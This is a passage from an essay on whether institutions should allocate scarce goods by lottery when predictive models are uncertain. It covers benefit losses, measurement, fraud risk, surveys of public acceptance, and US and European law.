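Any draw that sometimes passes over the person with the best prospects lowers the expected benefit. Jain and colleagues measured the loss on Swiss records from 2003 of people who had received no help in finding work. The aim was to identify those who would still be unemployed a year later, and each method selected a quarter of them. The table gives the share of selected people who did remain unemployed for a year:

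| Model | Places decided by draw | People in the draw | No draw | Draw where models disagree | Draw near the cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 6.8% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 15.0% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 39.0% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

For the first two models, the draw increased the share of places going to people who didn't need them by less than a percentage point. For the decision tree, a draw near the cut-off increased it by four points, because the draw decided almost three quarters of the places. An increase like that may be acceptable for a training course but not for a ventilator.

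The losses are small partly because the predictions are weak. 44% of the people in the records stayed unemployed for a year, so picking names at random would have been right 44% of the time, compared with about 63% for the best ranking. When a model separates people sharply, a draw of the same size causes larger losses.

*Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) compared two ways of using the disagreement between models that are almost equally accurate. A decision-maker can draw lots, or search those models for one that also treats people fairly. In the paper's case study, drawing lots near the cut-off beat every version of the search on every fairness measure, but reduced expected benefit by around 1%. The search often found many models that selected much the same people.

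Others would give up more benefit for the sake of fairness. *Fair by chance* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, considers scores that predict which patients will respond to a therapy. It recommends giving each patient a chance of treatment that matches their score, and accepts that the therapy may then do less good overall. The example of the 75% and 25% patients shows how much benefit can be lost, so a hospital would need to give the weaker patient's claim a lot of weight to accept the loss.

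### Would better measurement be a better use of the money?

If the score is noisy, an institution could pay for a better one. For a decision that affects someone's health or livelihood, a second test or a careful interview may well be worth more than a fair lottery. Better measurement also leaves fewer people near the cut-off for whom chance seems appropriate.

Extra effort can't always remove the need for a lottery. When two patients are equally sick and there is only one kidney, no test can show a difference between them or produce a second kidney. Extra effort may also achieve very little. According to Bouacida and Foucart's *Rituals of Reason* (2022), reviewers who work hard to rank similarly good funding proposals do hardly better than chance.

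Lotteries can improve measurement. An employer never finds out how the people it turned down would have performed, so a fixed rule can keep repeating a mistake about them. *Improving on a Lottery* (2025) points out that continuing to randomise preserves comparable groups of winners and losers, so an institution can learn who benefits. Replacing the lottery with a hard rule loses that information. An institution can therefore use a lottery while it improves its scores, and narrow the draw as they become more reliable.

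### Manipulation and mistrust

The loser also has to believe that the draw took place. *Screening with tolls and damages* (2025), an economic model of rationing, leaves lotteries out partly because people may suspect the organiser of cheating. It reports that lotteries for affordable housing have raised fears of faked draws and prompted calls for first-come-first-served waiting lists. Whistler, in Canada, used to allocate homes by lotteries and points but now uses a waiting list, because people see it as fair and it is easy to run. Lotteries can also tempt people to enter several times through relatives or other stand-ins.

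A public draw from published odds addresses the first worry, and checking identities addresses the second. Waiting lists favour people who hear about the opportunity early. *Improving on a Lottery* adds that chance can reduce the incentive to cheat, much as it can reduce the effort people put into raising their scores. But favouritism is easier to hide in a secret draw than behind a published cut-off, because an official can describe any result as luck.

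### Where nothing scarce is being shared

Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their proposal. A court has to establish whether the accusation against a defendant is true, and it must judge each defendant separately. Defendants do not compete for a limited supply of freedom. Tossing a coin between two similar defendants would therefore be unfair to the one who lost.

The Lipschitz condition has no such exception, so it supports randomising in more cases than Broome's theory does. If judges' decisions about detention had to satisfy the condition, and the defendants formed a connected chain, the judges would need to treat everyone alike or use chance. Several experiments with individual fairness use the COMPAS risk scores, which concern these decisions.

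Loans lie somewhere in between. A bank with a fixed sum to lend is dividing something scarce, but a bank that lends to everyone likely to repay is not. The vendor with the eight applicants has no limit on places, so it could give both applicants who scored 0.5 the same answer without depriving anyone. The scarcity argument for a lottery therefore does not apply, and the only remaining argument is that similar people should not face an abrupt difference. That argument has to justify rejecting by chance someone the vendor could have accepted.

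### Do people accept chance?

Most people in surveys prefer some other method to a lottery, but how strongly they prefer it depends on the alternative. *Lottery or Triage?* asked 15,380 people in 14 countries, between November 2020 and May 2021, to judge a plan for distributing COVID-19 vaccines among nurses. Half read that a lottery would decide, and half read that a committee of expert physicians would. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement with the lottery averaged 37.25 overall and ranged from 21.1 in Chile to 62.33 in India. The committee got more support than the lottery in every country.

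Meyer and colleagues analysed answers from 358 American adults, each of whom read about one of eight tasks, such as choosing whom to audit for tax or who gets an airline upgrade. In each task, two AI systems agreed with human experts equally often but sometimes disagreed with each other. The participants then chose between pairs of methods for settling such disagreements. They picked a human expert 79.5% of the time when that was an option, and a random outcome 27.9% of the time when that was. Only automatically imposing the worse outcome was about as unpopular as a random one.

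Some of the tasks, however, had nothing to do with scarcity. Letting chance decide whether a scan shows a tumour is a bad idea on any theory, including Broome's. Random outcomes were about 11 percentage points more popular when the decision gave people a benefit than when it punished them. Before seeing any list of methods, participants often suggested a random choice for airline upgrades, where seats are limited. Participants also preferred using the first model to choosing at random, which is puzzling because the two are equally unpredictable to someone who meets the system once and doesn't know what it will decide.

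In a 2025 experiment, participants decided which patient in a pair should get a ventilator. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* reports that they chose an equal-chance lottery for 20.3% of the pairs, and that 61.6% of participants did so at least once. Many people therefore seem to accept a lottery in some cases but reject it as a general method.

Bouacida and Foucart recruited 1,324 people online and had them vote on how to choose which half of their group would get a $1.60 bonus. One option was always a bet on whether the digits of a state lottery result would be odd or even. The alternative was one of three procedures that were just as unpredictable in practice: rock-paper-scissors, guessing which paintings a researcher preferred, or an algorithm whose workings were obviously arbitrary. When the alternative was one of the first two, which looked like tests of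 skill, 61% chose it over the lottery, compared with 43% when it was the arbitrary algorithm.

Participants were no better at predicting their results under one procedure than another, so a realistic expectation of winning can't explain their votes. Bouacida and Foucart conclude that people dislike openly random procedures most when the alternative lets them believe that merit decided. This is a problem for a fair classifier, because an opaque score can look like a judgement of merit even where it is nearly random. The vote against the arbitrary algorithm suggests that people might prefer an open lottery if they knew how arbitrary the score was.

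None of these experiments included a lottery that gives better odds to people with stronger claims, as Broome recommends. The results also don't settle what is fair, since people may accept a method because they misunderstand it. But an institution that needs public trust cannot ignore them.

### What the law allows

US administrative law disfavours random decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside federal agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Bouacida and Foucart cite the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Judulang v. Holder* as ruling that random devices are arbitrary, and so illegal, however hard it is to find reasons. This reads a little too much into the case. The court was reviewing a policy for deciding which immigrants facing deportation could ask to stay, not a lottery, and it mentioned a coin flip as an example of a method it would reject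 at once. A deportation hearing, like a criminal trial, does not allocate anything scarce.

The same government has used lotteries for green cards, work visas, military conscription and jury service, so US law does not ban chance altogether. An agency's lottery is much easier to defend legally if a statute provides for it than if the agency introduces it itself. The Act also applies only to federal agencies, not to private banks and employers.

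In England, the School Admissions Code of 2014 forbids local authorities from using random allocation as the main way to fill oversubscribed schools, though cities such as Birmingham use it as a last resort. France used lotteries to settle ties for university places until 2018, when it adopted a system with many more criteria. French-speaking Belgium dropped random allocation to popular secondary schools after about a year, by which time some parents and newspapers had named it the "lottery law". In each case, the opposition concerned scarce school or university places.

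Machine learning raises the legal question even where nobody intends a lottery, because training a model involves random steps. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) connects the resulting variation in predictions with legal ideas of arbitrariness and due process. An agency that defends its model as consistent may find that a second training run would have reversed many of its decisions.

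Anti-discrimination law applies mainly to the odds each applicant gets. A lender that gave people worse odds because of their race would be discriminating even if it then drew the winners honestly, while a draw with equal odds for everyone takes no account of race. The results can still cause trouble in court, because someone who suspects discrimination often looks for a person of another race who had a similar record and got a better outcome, and a lottery produces such pairs by design. A lender that uses one therefore has to record each applicant's odds and the draw, or it cannot show that chance explains the difference.
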